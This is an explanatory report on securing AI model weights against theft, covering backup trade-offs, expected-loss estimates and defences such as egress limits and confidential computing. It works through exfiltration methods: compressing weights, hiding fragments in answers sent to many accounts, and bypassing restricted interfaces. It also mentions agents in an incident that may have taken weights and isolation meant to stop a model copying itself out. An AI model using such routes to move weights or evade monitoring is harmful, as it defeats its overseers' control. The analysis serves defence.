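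Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reports that fire and smoke probably did serious damage to all three of Yandex's supercomputers, and that replacing their NVIDIA chips could take years. A developer can copy model weights to another site in hours but needs working chips to run the model, so beyond the first few copies, more backups do little to keep it available.

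Spreading systems across sites helps when the other sites have machines to run them. Russian forces destroyed a Kyiv data centre belonging to the hosting company MiroHost on 23 September, but the loss affected only about one customer in twenty. Stokel-Walker, in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, attributes this to computing capacity that MiroHost had reserved in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026) argues that Russia was left more exposed than Ukraine because Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, while Russia's policies and Western sanctions concentrated its own at home.

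Spreading weights across sites complicates defending them against spies. The draft SL5 standard keeps weights in enclaves, each inside one building, and every additional site needs its own guards, vetted staff and secure hardware. Planners of a major AI data-centre project in the UAE are considering both dispersed sites and underground, blast-resistant construction, according to the Reuters report in The Times of Israel. Building underground protects the existing copy without the additional copies that dispersal usually requires.

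### How many copies to keep

Each extra backup copy of the weights makes it less likely that every copy is lost but more likely that at least one is exposed. Suppose each copy independently has a 5 per cent chance per year of being destroyed and a 1 per cent chance of being exposed (both figures are invented). With *n* copies, the yearly chance of losing them all is 0.05ⁿ, and the chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

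| Copies | Chance of losing every copy in a year | Chance that at least one is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 4.9% |

The second copy of the weights removes 95 per cent of the risk of total loss. The fourth and fifth copies reduce that risk by almost nothing, but each raises the risk of exposure by nearly a percentage point.

Copies of data do not fail independently, as customers in Strasbourg and Bahrain found. If a single disaster with a 1 per cent annual chance would destroy every copy, the annual risk of total loss is at least 1 per cent, however many copies there are. Two copies stored far apart are therefore safer than five in the same city, and they give a thief fewer copies to steal.

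Encryption eases the conflict for backups. A thief who copies an encrypted backup gets nothing useful without the key, so the developer can store the file at a distant site that it trusts less. The developer must still protect the key from theft and loss, because losing the only key is as bad as losing the weights. But the key is tiny, and the developer can split it among five people so that any three can reconstruct it. The key is then recoverable even if two people lose their parts, and a thief would have to obtain three.

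This doesn't protect the copies that serve customers, since a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model. It also doesn't guarantee that a backup will work. A developer can only check that by restoring the backup, which creates another readable copy of the weights. The developer should therefore test the restore inside a cluster as well protected as the original, and delete the copy afterwards.

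## How to weigh frequent small failures against a rare theft

A developer may correct dozens of wrong settings a year and never, as far as it knows, have a model stolen. To divide a budget between the two problems, it has to measure them on the same scale. Risk analysts often use expected loss, the average loss per year over a very long run of similar years.

### The expected yearly loss

The developer lists the causes that could lead to a theft, makes the same calculation for each and adds up the results:

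expected yearly loss = sum over causes of (events per year × chance that one event ends with weights leaving × loss if they do)

Each theft must count under only one cause, or a break-in through an open folder would count as both an intrusion and a misconfiguration. In the example below, every theft by a determined intruder counts as an intrusion. The misconfiguration row covers only cases where someone comes across exposed weights and copies them. The inputs are illustrative.

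| Cause | Events per year | Chance that one ends in theft | Expected thefts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfigurations | 40 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.002 |
| Serious intrusion attempts | 2 | 1 in 20 | 0.1 |

That is one theft in 500 years from misconfigurations and one in ten years from intrusions. Intrusion attempts are 20 times rarer than misconfigurations but cause 50 times as many thefts. Nobody has published real values for the third column, and RAND's expert scores do not measure them.

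Misconfigurations also cost money when nobody steals anything. Forty a year, at $50,000 each in staff time and lost service, cost $2 million. The expected annual loss from theft exceeds that if a theft would cost the developer more than about $20 million, roughly a quarter of what RAND cites for training GPT-4. If only one in 200 intrusion attempts succeeded, that threshold would rise to about $167 million, and a developer with a cheap model could reasonably worry more about its everyday failures.

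### When an intruder needs a wrong setting

Suppose half of the successful intrusions depend on a misconfiguration, such as the over-permissive account at Hugging Face. Those intrusions account for 0.05 thefts a year. If the developer halves its misconfigurations, and this halves the chance that an intruder finds the one he needs, it prevents 0.025 thefts a year. That is more than ten times the 0.002 thefts a year that misconfigurations cause directly. It also prevents half of those direct thefts, or 0.001 a year, for a total of 0.026.

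Halving the number of wrong settings prevents fewer thefts if an intruder needs only one that is useful to him. With 40 wrong settings, each with a 10 per cent chance of being useful, he finds at least one useful setting 98.5 per cent of the time. With 20, he still finds one 88 per cent of the time. The halving therefore prevents only about 0.005 thefts through intrusions, though this is still more than double the direct contribution.

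Intruders who find one route closed may also try another:

| Share of blocked intruders who get in another way | Thefts by intruders prevented per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.025 |
| Half | 0.0125 |
| Nine in ten | 0.0025 |
| All | 0 |

The 0.001 from accidental exposure remains in every row, since nobody in those cases was trying to get in. Criminals who will accept any victim belong near the top of the table because they will often move on to a different company. A spy agency that wants one particular model belongs near the bottom.

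### Thefts prevented per dollar

Suppose the work on settings costs $1 million a year. For $2 million, the developer could instead add a barrier at the last step. It would stop a quarter of intrusions, regardless of how the intruder got in, and so prevent 0.025 thefts. If no blocked intruder switches to another route, the settings work prevents 0.026 thefts per million dollars and the barrier prevents 0.0125. The barrier prevents more thefts per dollar once more than about 54 per cent of the intruders blocked by better settings find another way in.

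Eighty misconfigurations, each half as dangerous, would give the same ranking as 40. A developer should therefore rank controls by the thefts they prevent per unit of cost, however common or rare the causes they address. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) presents a five-phase method for protecting infrastructure that likewise ends with a benefit-cost analysis, after assessments of scenarios, consequences, vulnerabilities and threats.

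The reductions in theft don't add up, either. If the settings work has already cut thefts by intruders from 0.1 to 0.075 a year, the same barrier prevents about 0.019 thefts a year instead of 0.025. The developer therefore has to redo the ranking after each purchase.

### Which conclusions survive other inputs

The next table changes the example's inputs and shows what halving misconfigurations would save in total.

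| Inputs | Thefts from misconfiguration alone | Thefts by intruders | Prevented by halving misconfigurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.026 |
| Misconfigurations ten times as dangerous | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.035 |
| Intrusions a tenth as likely to succeed | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.0035 |
| Both of these changes | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0125 |
| Only one intrusion in ten needs a misconfiguration | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
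| Original example, but 80 per cent of blocked intruders switch | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.006 |

Intrusions still rank above misconfigurations if only one of the two chances changes tenfold, but below them if both do. The fourth row could well apply to a developer that few capable attackers have noticed and whose staff scatter checkpoints across loosely managed storage.

Fixing settings helps mainly by hindering intruders if the thefts that an intruder could carry out only through a misconfiguration outnumber the accidental ones. This is true in every row except the fourth.

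### Whether anyone can know the inputs

Some specialists reject this kind of calculation. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence” for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*, Cox (2008) identified limitations that can make a formula of the same form, which American agencies used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure, a poor guide to spending. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that attackers often know things defenders don't, so defenders cannot give valid probabilities for actions that depend on this knowledge. An article in *Communications of the ACM* goes further and calls security risk unmeasurable, partly because attackers who cannot exploit one weakness often try another.

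The formula can mislead because attackers can change targets. For example, a developer keeps weights in a main store and a backup, and expects one attack a year. Nine in ten past attacks were on the main store. An attack there has a 10 per cent chance of success, compared with 8 per cent at the backup. If the developer cuts the chance at the main store to 1 per cent, expected thefts fall from 0.098 to 0.017 a year, assuming the same share of attacks still goes to each store. But an attacker who notices the improvement will go for the backup, and the real figure will be 0.08.

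A more valuable model may also attract more theft attempts. If its value and the number of attempts both double, the expected loss quadruples.

These are good reasons not to treat 0.102 thefts a year as a forecast, but they count less strongly against making the comparison at all. A developer has to divide its budget somehow, and any division depends on guesses about the same quantities. Writing the guesses down lets colleagues challenge them and helps the developer look for measures that do well under every plausible guess, including the guess that attackers switch.

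### Losses that fall on other people

The average loss over many years is a good guide to how much to spend on preventing outages, because a company has many of them and can adjust its spending after each one. After a theft of model weights, the developer can protect its next model better, but it cannot recover the stolen one however much it spends. A cautious developer would therefore pay somewhat more than the expected loss to prevent a theft.

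Much of the harm from a theft might fall on people outside the company. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the extra cybercrime that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would enable if its weights were open to everyone. The extra harm is about $27 billion a year if existing cybercrime causes $100 billion, and about $272 billion if it causes $1 trillion. The range comes entirely from the baseline, since the extra harm is always 27 per cent of it. The true figure could be higher, because the calculation bases the number of extra attacks on the existing number, and AI may weaken that link.

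A thief who kept the weights private would do far less damage than open release, but even 1 per cent of the lowest estimate for open release is $272 million a year. At 0.1 thefts a year, a developer that counted only its own loss of, say, $200 million would pay up to $20 million a year to remove the risk. If it also counted one year of harm to outsiders, at $272 million, it would pay up to $47 million a year. RAND notes that when a developer is responsible for more than its own finances, one security team's idiosyncratic view of the risk can affect far more than the company.

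The right level of security also depends on the kind of harm a stolen model could cause. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends security level 2 for models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because defences against some of these threats are hard to build and a leak could be highly damaging. It recommends the same level for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, but argues against security that greatly slows innovation, because the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends level 4, provided the whole field adopts it.

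### Why a stolen model may be worth little

Anyone can legally download models that are nearly as good as the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a public closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Four past and current flagship open models, from Llama 3.1 to Amazon's Ergo, were between 71 and 175 days behind when their weights were released. A thief who steals a closed model on its release day therefore gains a lead of a few months over people who use open models.

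The gap between open and closed models is wider for hacking. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares the best open model at hacking with closed models from half a year earlier. This gap is more relevant to estimates of harm from cybercrime.

The thief also needs machines to run the model. Kimi K3, for example, is an open model of about 1.56 terabytes. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, one recommended set-up for it uses 64 or more AI chips, and another needs at least eight NVIDIA GB300s, with more for a busy service. This rules out most amateurs but would be little obstacle to a state or a large company.

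*CloakLM* warns that a competitor could serve stolen weights at negligible marginal cost and wipe out the original developer's advantage. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling access. He argues that even a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices, and that a developer whose unreleased model was stolen could release it and undercut the thief. Banerjee has the better argument about open sale, because a low marginal cost helps only those who already own the chips. A thief selling openly would also risk identification. Banerjee suggests that developers could train a model to react to a secret passphrase, then try the phrase on a suspect service. Neither price competition nor the risk of identification by passphrase applies to a thief who uses the model privately.

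Attackers have easier ways to get much of what stolen weights would give them. In September 2026 three American agencies warned that six China-based firms had used distillation on an industrial scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Criminals can also steal a company's login and run up its bill. Google found that such "LLMJacking" has cost some victims more than $100,000 in a day, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). These criminals need no chips of their own, but the victim can revoke their access and the developer's safeguards still apply.

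The popularity of distillation is ambiguous evidence about the value of weights. Distillation gives rivals a cheaper alternative to theft, but its popularity also shows how much they want these capabilities. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. If so, open models may stay close to the frontier partly because distillation works. If developers learned to block it, open models would probably fall further behind, and a stolen copy would become more valuable because rivals would no longer have the alternative.

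### Why an unreleased model may be worth more

*AI Security Priorities* warns that a rival who steals weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". The 93-day gap makes this seem unlikely for models already on sale, but it is more plausible for models that developers keep to themselves. Raschka's comparison covers only public models, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a thief takes a model six months before its release, and open models match it three months after release, the thief's lead over open models is nine months.

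The thief's use of those months matters more than their number. Banerjee imagines an internal model that makes its developer's AI research five times as fast. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research and might overtake the leader. According to the Google DeepMind framework, acceleration should come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, so the weights alone would have less effect. A thief would also need chips for experiments. Both requirements make the weights less valuable to a thief, but a well-equipped laboratory could build its own workflows, and it would already have the weights, which are the hardest part to reproduce.

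A model's age affects its commercial value and its danger differently. A two-year-old model may be worth nothing to a competitor and still help someone make a weapon, if nobody has built a defence in the meantime. Free alternatives reduce this harm only when they can do the same dangerous thing. RAND points out that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value.

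The loss from theft is probably modest for a released model with close open rivals, so ordinary failures deserve a large share of attention. If an unreleased model speeds up research or has dangerous abilities that no open model matches, the loss could be large enough to justify expensive protection even at a very low yearly risk. One developer can hold both kinds of model, so a single estimate of the loss for all its weights would be misleading.

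### What a few quiet years show

The clean public record that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described now applies at most to frontier developers' own models. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, said that a breach in October 2026 had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of customer accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

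Even a record with no thefts is weak evidence about the size of a small risk. If the yearly chance of theft is *p*, and years are independent, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A developer therefore has a 73 per cent chance of going three years without a theft if the yearly risk is 10 per cent, as in the example, and a 97 per cent chance if it is 1 per cent. Someone who initially thought these two risks equally likely should, after three years without a theft, still give the higher one a probability of 43 per cent.

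Three years without a theft are strong evidence only against very high risks. Statisticians often rule out values that would make the observed result less than 5 per cent likely. By that standard, these three years rule out only yearly risks above 63 per cent. A developer would need about 298 years without a theft to rule out yearly risks above 1 per cent.

Pooling several developers helps, but undetected thefts take away much of the benefit. Five developers over three years provide fifteen developer-years. If each faces a yearly risk of 10 per cent, the chance that the public knows of no theft is:

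- 21 per cent if every theft comes to light
- 46 per cent if half do
- 86 per cent if one in ten does

On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 forecasters gave a 7 per cent chance that someone would confirm by the end of 2026 that the agents in the July 2026 incident had taken OpenAI weights. The chance that they took the weights could be higher, since a theft can go unconfirmed.

Past years without a theft are also a poor guide to the future, because for most of them attackers did not have agents that can search for flaws by the hundred. A developer can learn faster from more frequent events. If it sees twenty intruders get past the outer defences in a year and two of them reach a machine that can read checkpoints, it can roughly estimate the chance of that step at 10 per cent. It can then test the remaining steps itself instead of waiting for a theft.

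## Which protections the evidence puts first

Nobody has the data to rank protections by thefts prevented per dollar, which would be ideal, but a rough order is possible. Some measures help against accidental leaks, criminals and spies, and most of these are cheap. Others limit the damage once an intruder is inside. Measures designed to stop attacks by leading states cost the most and take years to put in place.

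Even the best-known developers have work left before they reach that last group. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below RAND's security level 3 (SL-3), which is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. The ratings come from two unnamed people. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

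RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks SL3 into 262 controls, adapted from a NIST catalogue, and says that a developer can implement them step by step within six to twelve months. That may be optimistic, because RAND (2024) also thought that developers could take its most urgent steps within a year, and two and a half years later the two companies reportedly still fall short.

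### Where to start

Holders of all three views would support the six measures below.

| Measure | Ordinary failures it covers | Attackers it hinders | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and reduce copies | Forgotten stores | All, including states | Researchers lose old checkpoints |
| Narrow who and what can read the weights | Over-broad roles | Insiders, and anyone with a stolen account | Delays when someone needs access |
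| Check settings automatically | Open links and firewall rules | Mostly amateurs and criminals | Engineers' time, and some blocked changes |
| Patch exposed systems fast | Known software faults | Anyone relying on known flaws | Interruptions and faulty updates |
| Limit contractors' access | Shared files and accounts | Dishonest outsiders, and intruders at a supplier | Slower work with partners |
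| Staff alerts at all hours | Alarms that nobody reads | Noisy intruders more than patient spies | Five or six people per post |

The list of copies comes first because a developer cannot protect a copy it doesn't know about. Staff record every place that holds weights, a program searches storage for other very large files, and staff delete the copies nobody needs. Deletion works against every attacker, even a leading state, because the file no longer exists. The search can miss a copy that someone has compressed or split up. In July 2026, OpenAI found one last checkpoint six days after staff thought they had shut down everything that used the model.

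A developer can also mark each copy of the weights it keeps. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) hid a 128-bit code in one layer of a model's weights, long enough to record the time and the data centre. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one chip, and the mark survived further training. It could show which store a stolen copy came from, and so which control failed, but it doesn't prevent theft. Brown and colleagues did not test the mark against deliberate attempts to remove it.

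The next step is to reduce the number of people and programs that can read the weights. Companies often forget to count administrators who can edit the access list and so give themselves permission. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, calls for checking these permissions at least every six months. An engineer who changes teams the day after a check could keep access for half a year, unless permissions expire automatically.

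Automatic checks of settings should run before and after a change. The first check compares the proposed settings with written rules, such as a ban on storage links that last more than an hour, and blocks any that break them. The second examines the live system, because engineers sometimes bypass the normal procedure in an emergency. It should also try to open the files from outside. Azure showed Microsoft's exposed storage account as private, so a program that only read that setting would have missed the exposure.

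Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes similar controls on changes to sensitive code: additional reviews, cryptographic signatures and a named team responsible for each critical part. Claude saves time by helping with routine reviews, but it can miss things too. Exceptions are usually the weak point, and Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work it still had to do.

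Fast patching matters most for systems that anyone on the internet can reach. Taking such a system off the internet is better still, because its flaws then become much harder to exploit. Neither measure stops a zero-day attack, which exploits a flaw before a patch exists. Engineers can try an update on a few machines first, which catches many faulty updates but leaves the other machines exposed for longer. A training run can stop for an update and resume from a checkpoint, while a public service needs spare machines to take over during the update.

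Both known leaks of weights came through outsiders who held complete files, so contractors should use a model through an account wherever possible. Anthropic requires partners that must host the weights themselves to have controls equivalent to its own, including multi-factor sign-in, access logs and approval before anyone deploys a model. A contract cannot stop someone from sharing an account, as a contractor's employee reportedly did with Claude Mythos Preview. Accounts should therefore expire when the job ends, and the developer should look for accounts in use from several places at once.

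When an alert arrives, someone must be awake and allowed to stop a job. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or five or six allowing for holidays and illness. Any sizeable company can afford that. Anthropic had 5.2 per cent of its employees in security and related roles in May 2025. But more staff don't help if they dismiss the alert, as happened at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A decoy checkpoint that nobody has a reason to open helps here, because almost every alert it produces deserves attention.

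### Measures that still work after a break-in

An intruder with a zero-day may get past all of these measures. The developer then depends on whatever controls stop an intruder who has compromised an account or machine from getting a usable copy of the weights.

Most people who work with a model need its answers or measurements of its behaviour, not the weights file. A restricted interface accepts a fixed set of requests, such as running a test, carries them out where the weights are stored and returns only the results. RAND includes such interfaces at level 3 and advises developers to keep the code behind them small and well established. The interfaces stop an employee, or someone with the employee's password, from simply copying the file. RAND thinks they also ease the dispute over how many people should have access, since access is less risky when nobody can take the weights away.

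Researchers who can use a model only through an interface can't run experiments the interface doesn't support. An interface can also expose some of the model's weights. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work that extracted a model's exact final layer through ordinary customer access.

An intruder who controls the machine can bypass the interface. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by making the weights readable only inside a protected part of the hardware. A separate server holds the key and releases it only after the hardware has proved which software it is running, so an altered program can't get the key. This protects against dishonest cloud administrators and intruders who escape from a container, as Wiz's researchers did through NVIDIA's toolkit. It fails if the approved program has a flaw, because that program has to read the weights. It also makes faults harder to diagnose,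 since engineers can't look inside a running job either.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, though RAND did not consider it ready for production in mid-2024. A developer should probably adopt it first on the servers that handle customer requests, where the weights are most spread out and other companies often run the machines.

Two-person approval protects against the misuse of a single account. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights must sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A thief with one stolen password would also have to fool a colleague. The system takes little effort if requests are rare. If they are frequent, approvers start to click without reading, and the second person adds almost no protection.

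There are two larger gaps. Programs read weights too often for a person to approve each read, so approval would have done little against the Hugging Face intruders, who moved around with credentials taken from servers. Anthropic's standard also excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers it claims to stop, meaning anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The approval system still makes theft harder for these people.

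### How slowly the weights should be able to leave

Limits on outbound data are the last barrier, and they work however the intruder got in. Sending one terabyte takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

A thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights first. Thieves can compress a model further than developers do, because the compressed copy doesn't have to run efficiently and they can repair the damage later with more training. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. After some retraining, it scored 54.9 per cent on a standard test of knowledge, against 56.5 per cent for the original. A model with 7 billion parameters dropped more, from 70.5 to 61.2 per cent at 2.26 bits, but it had only a twentieth of the retraining.

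The estimated achievable compression is 16 to 100 times, though the upper end is much less certain. For a model with 70 billion parameters, weights compressed to 0.1 bits each still closely matched the originals, but whether the compressed model worked was not fully tested.

The table applies these results to a model with a trillion parameters. The one-terabyte version already uses 8 bits per parameter, so compressing it to 1.15 bits per parameter makes it about seven times smaller, not sixteen.

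| Limit on outgoing data | 1 terabyte (8 bits per parameter) | 144 gigabytes (1.15 bits) | 12.5 gigabytes (0.1 bits, unproven) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 32 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 13 days | 28 hours |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 4.4 months | 12 days |

A developer can base the limit on how long it takes to notice an intruder. Mandiant's median for espionage was 122 days. For copying to take that long, the limit would have to be about 760 kilobits per second for the one-terabyte file, but only about 110 for the 144-gigabyte version. Half of the intrusions took longer than the median to detect, so a cautious developer would set a lower limit. The limit of 50 kilobits per second would delay a two-terabyte file for ten years, but the 144-gigabyte version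 for only about nine months.

A public service could not work within limits this low. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text, which adds up to three terabytes a day. A cap high enough to allow that traffic would also allow a whole model to leave every eight hours, so the developer also has to inspect outgoing data and block anything that doesn't look like an answer.

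A thief could respond by opening accounts and hiding pieces of the weights inside the answers sent to them. Brown and colleagues estimate how long this would take:

days needed = (size of the model in bits × compression) ÷ (bits per user per day × number of accounts × share of each answer that can carry hidden data)

One example assumes a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, up to 200,000 accounts and a thief who can hide stolen data in a tenth of each answer. With text alone, the theft takes 6,000 days, or 188 if the thief compresses the weights 32-fold. If each user also receives one image a day, it takes 118 days without compression and under four with it. Developers can therefore slow this kind of theft considerably by generating images and speech on separate machines, so that the servers holding the language model send out only text.

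How well a limit works also depends heavily on monitoring. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day, which gives the thief an 83 per cent chance of going unnoticed for the full 188 days. If the daily chance of detection were 1 per cent, the thief's chance would fall to about 15 per cent.

Compression can also help the defender. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model shorten its answers and then encoded them using a language model, which reduced them to about 3 per cent of their original size. If a smaller model outside the protected network expanded the answers, the developer could serve the same users with a limit on outgoing data roughly thirty times lower. This would require extra computing, and users would receive reworded answers.

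In another experiment, a small model received only ten yes-or-no answers from a large one. This closed 7 to 72 per cent of the gap between their scores, depending on the test. But the small model often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so a second attempt at the problem accounted for much of the gain. The rewriting method looks closer to practical use.

Anthropic has described its own limits on outbound data in more detail than most. It announced these "preliminary" limits in May 2025 as one of more than 100 controls. It expected the rates to eventually be low enough that even an attacker who had compromised much else would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. Anthropic said that introducing the limits had already improved detection by forcing it to learn how data was leaving its systems. That benefit is believable, and it comes before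 the limits are tight enough to stop anyone. Anthropic did not publish the rates, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

A limit on outbound data fails if any exit, such as a backup line or a maintenance network, lacks one. It also doesn't stop a person from walking out with a disk. Legitimately moving a twelve-terabyte checkpoint to another site requires an exception to the limit, and an intruder would look for that exception.

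### Projects that take years

A developer defending against a leading state has to assume that the state will eventually defeat its software. Isolation removes the outside connection or reduces it to something very simple. A data diode, for example, is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, so an intruder cannot send weights back along the line that brings in requests.

RAND combines diodes with strict separation between parts of the system and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. It says developers could build such sites today to run finished models. This is more hopeful than its 2024 view that level 5 was out of reach, but it doesn't extend to training, which needs frequent code changes that these sites are designed to avoid. Isolation also slows patching, and attackers could hide malicious code in the updates that staff still have to bring in.

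Vetting hardware is meant to stop attackers who tamper with equipment before it arrives. The developer buys from a short list of suppliers, inspects deliveries and, at the highest level, has parts made to its own design. No inspection can rule out a change hidden inside a chip. TIME's *Exclusive Report* covers an April 2025 study by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. They found that many critical data-centre components come mostly or only from China, often with waits of several years. A developer that avoids Chinese suppliers may wait even longer.

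Edouard Harris warned that companies could end up with dozens of sites that they cannot upgrade to the necessary security. Harris and his brother also heard of one theft of intellectual property from an American company's AI data centre. They did not name the company, so the account adds little to the public record, but the warning about the sites doesn't depend on it.

Screening staff is the main defence against planted or recruited insiders. The European code lists background checks for anyone who might gain access to unreleased weights, and periodic tests of employees' integrity. A check at hiring would help against operatives like the North Koreans who obtained jobs at Mandiant's clients. It would probably have missed Linwei Ding, who had worked at Google for about three years before he began copying files. Continued monitoring might catch such a person, but it reduces trust and makes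 recruitment harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting research secrets at the highest security levels will require restrictions on remote work and travel, and possibly government help.

### What the law requires

In Europe, the AI Act sets the binding rules, and following the code of practice is one optional way to comply. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 and that the Commission could enforce them a year later. The code's drafters assumed that its security chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

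It is the most specific of the current documents. Besides the register of copies and the six-monthly checks, it calls for:

- encryption of at least 256-bit strength, with the keys in a dedicated security chip
- alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage
- hardened interfaces, using methods such as limits on output
- isolated environments that stop a model from copying itself out
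- an initial report to the authorities within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious breach, including the theft of its weights

The code gives no figure for the output limit, the speed of patching or the number of people with access, and it includes confidential computing only "as appropriate". Companies choose which attackers to defend against, though they must include outside criminals and insiders. They may also replace most of the listed measures with others that achieve the same aim, if they explain why.

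The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. By Raschka's measure, an open model could catch up with a closed one about three months after release. The closed model might still be better at hacking, where open models lag further behind, so a developer that relied on overall scores could drop its protections too early.

California's SB 53, by contrast, names no particular control. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". They must follow it, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. Because developers write their own frameworks, a developer that commits to few protections is required to provide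 few. The law bans materially false statements about compliance, but lets companies redact details to protect their security.

The frameworks were voluntary before they became law, and according to GovAI they served as a foundation for the Californian and European rules. Anthropic describes its first version as a set of if-then commitments, in which a more capable model would trigger stricter safeguards against theft. That version also included a promise to pause development if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July is organised around recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap and published risk reports with external review. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state-backed hackers, and said that no leading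 developer had reached the necessary level.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The most useful requirement might be a test in which outsiders try to copy a decoy checkpoint, because none of these documents shows whether the controls work.

### Where the three views would still differ

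People who put configuration first would finish the list of weight copies and the automatic checks before buying anything complicated, because confidential computing and egress limits add hundreds of settings that someone can get wrong. This is a good argument for a developer whose checkpoints are scattered across loosely managed storage, but a weaker one for a developer that already keeps a few copies under tight control.

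People most concerned about software flaws and stolen credentials would put patching ahead of the checks and introduce confidential computing and two-person approval sooner. That order suits customer-facing servers, which run a lot of exposed software. For checkpoints in cloud storage, they would start with credentials, and the work would be much like what people most concerned about configuration recommend.

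The widest disagreement is over when to start the projects that defend against state attackers. Waiting is reasonable for a released model when open models are nearly as capable, but not for a developer that expects to have a model within a few years that can speed up AI research. Even that developer doesn't have to pay for everything now, and RAND recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes. These cost far less than a finished site and let most of the staff who fix settings and install patches continue that work.
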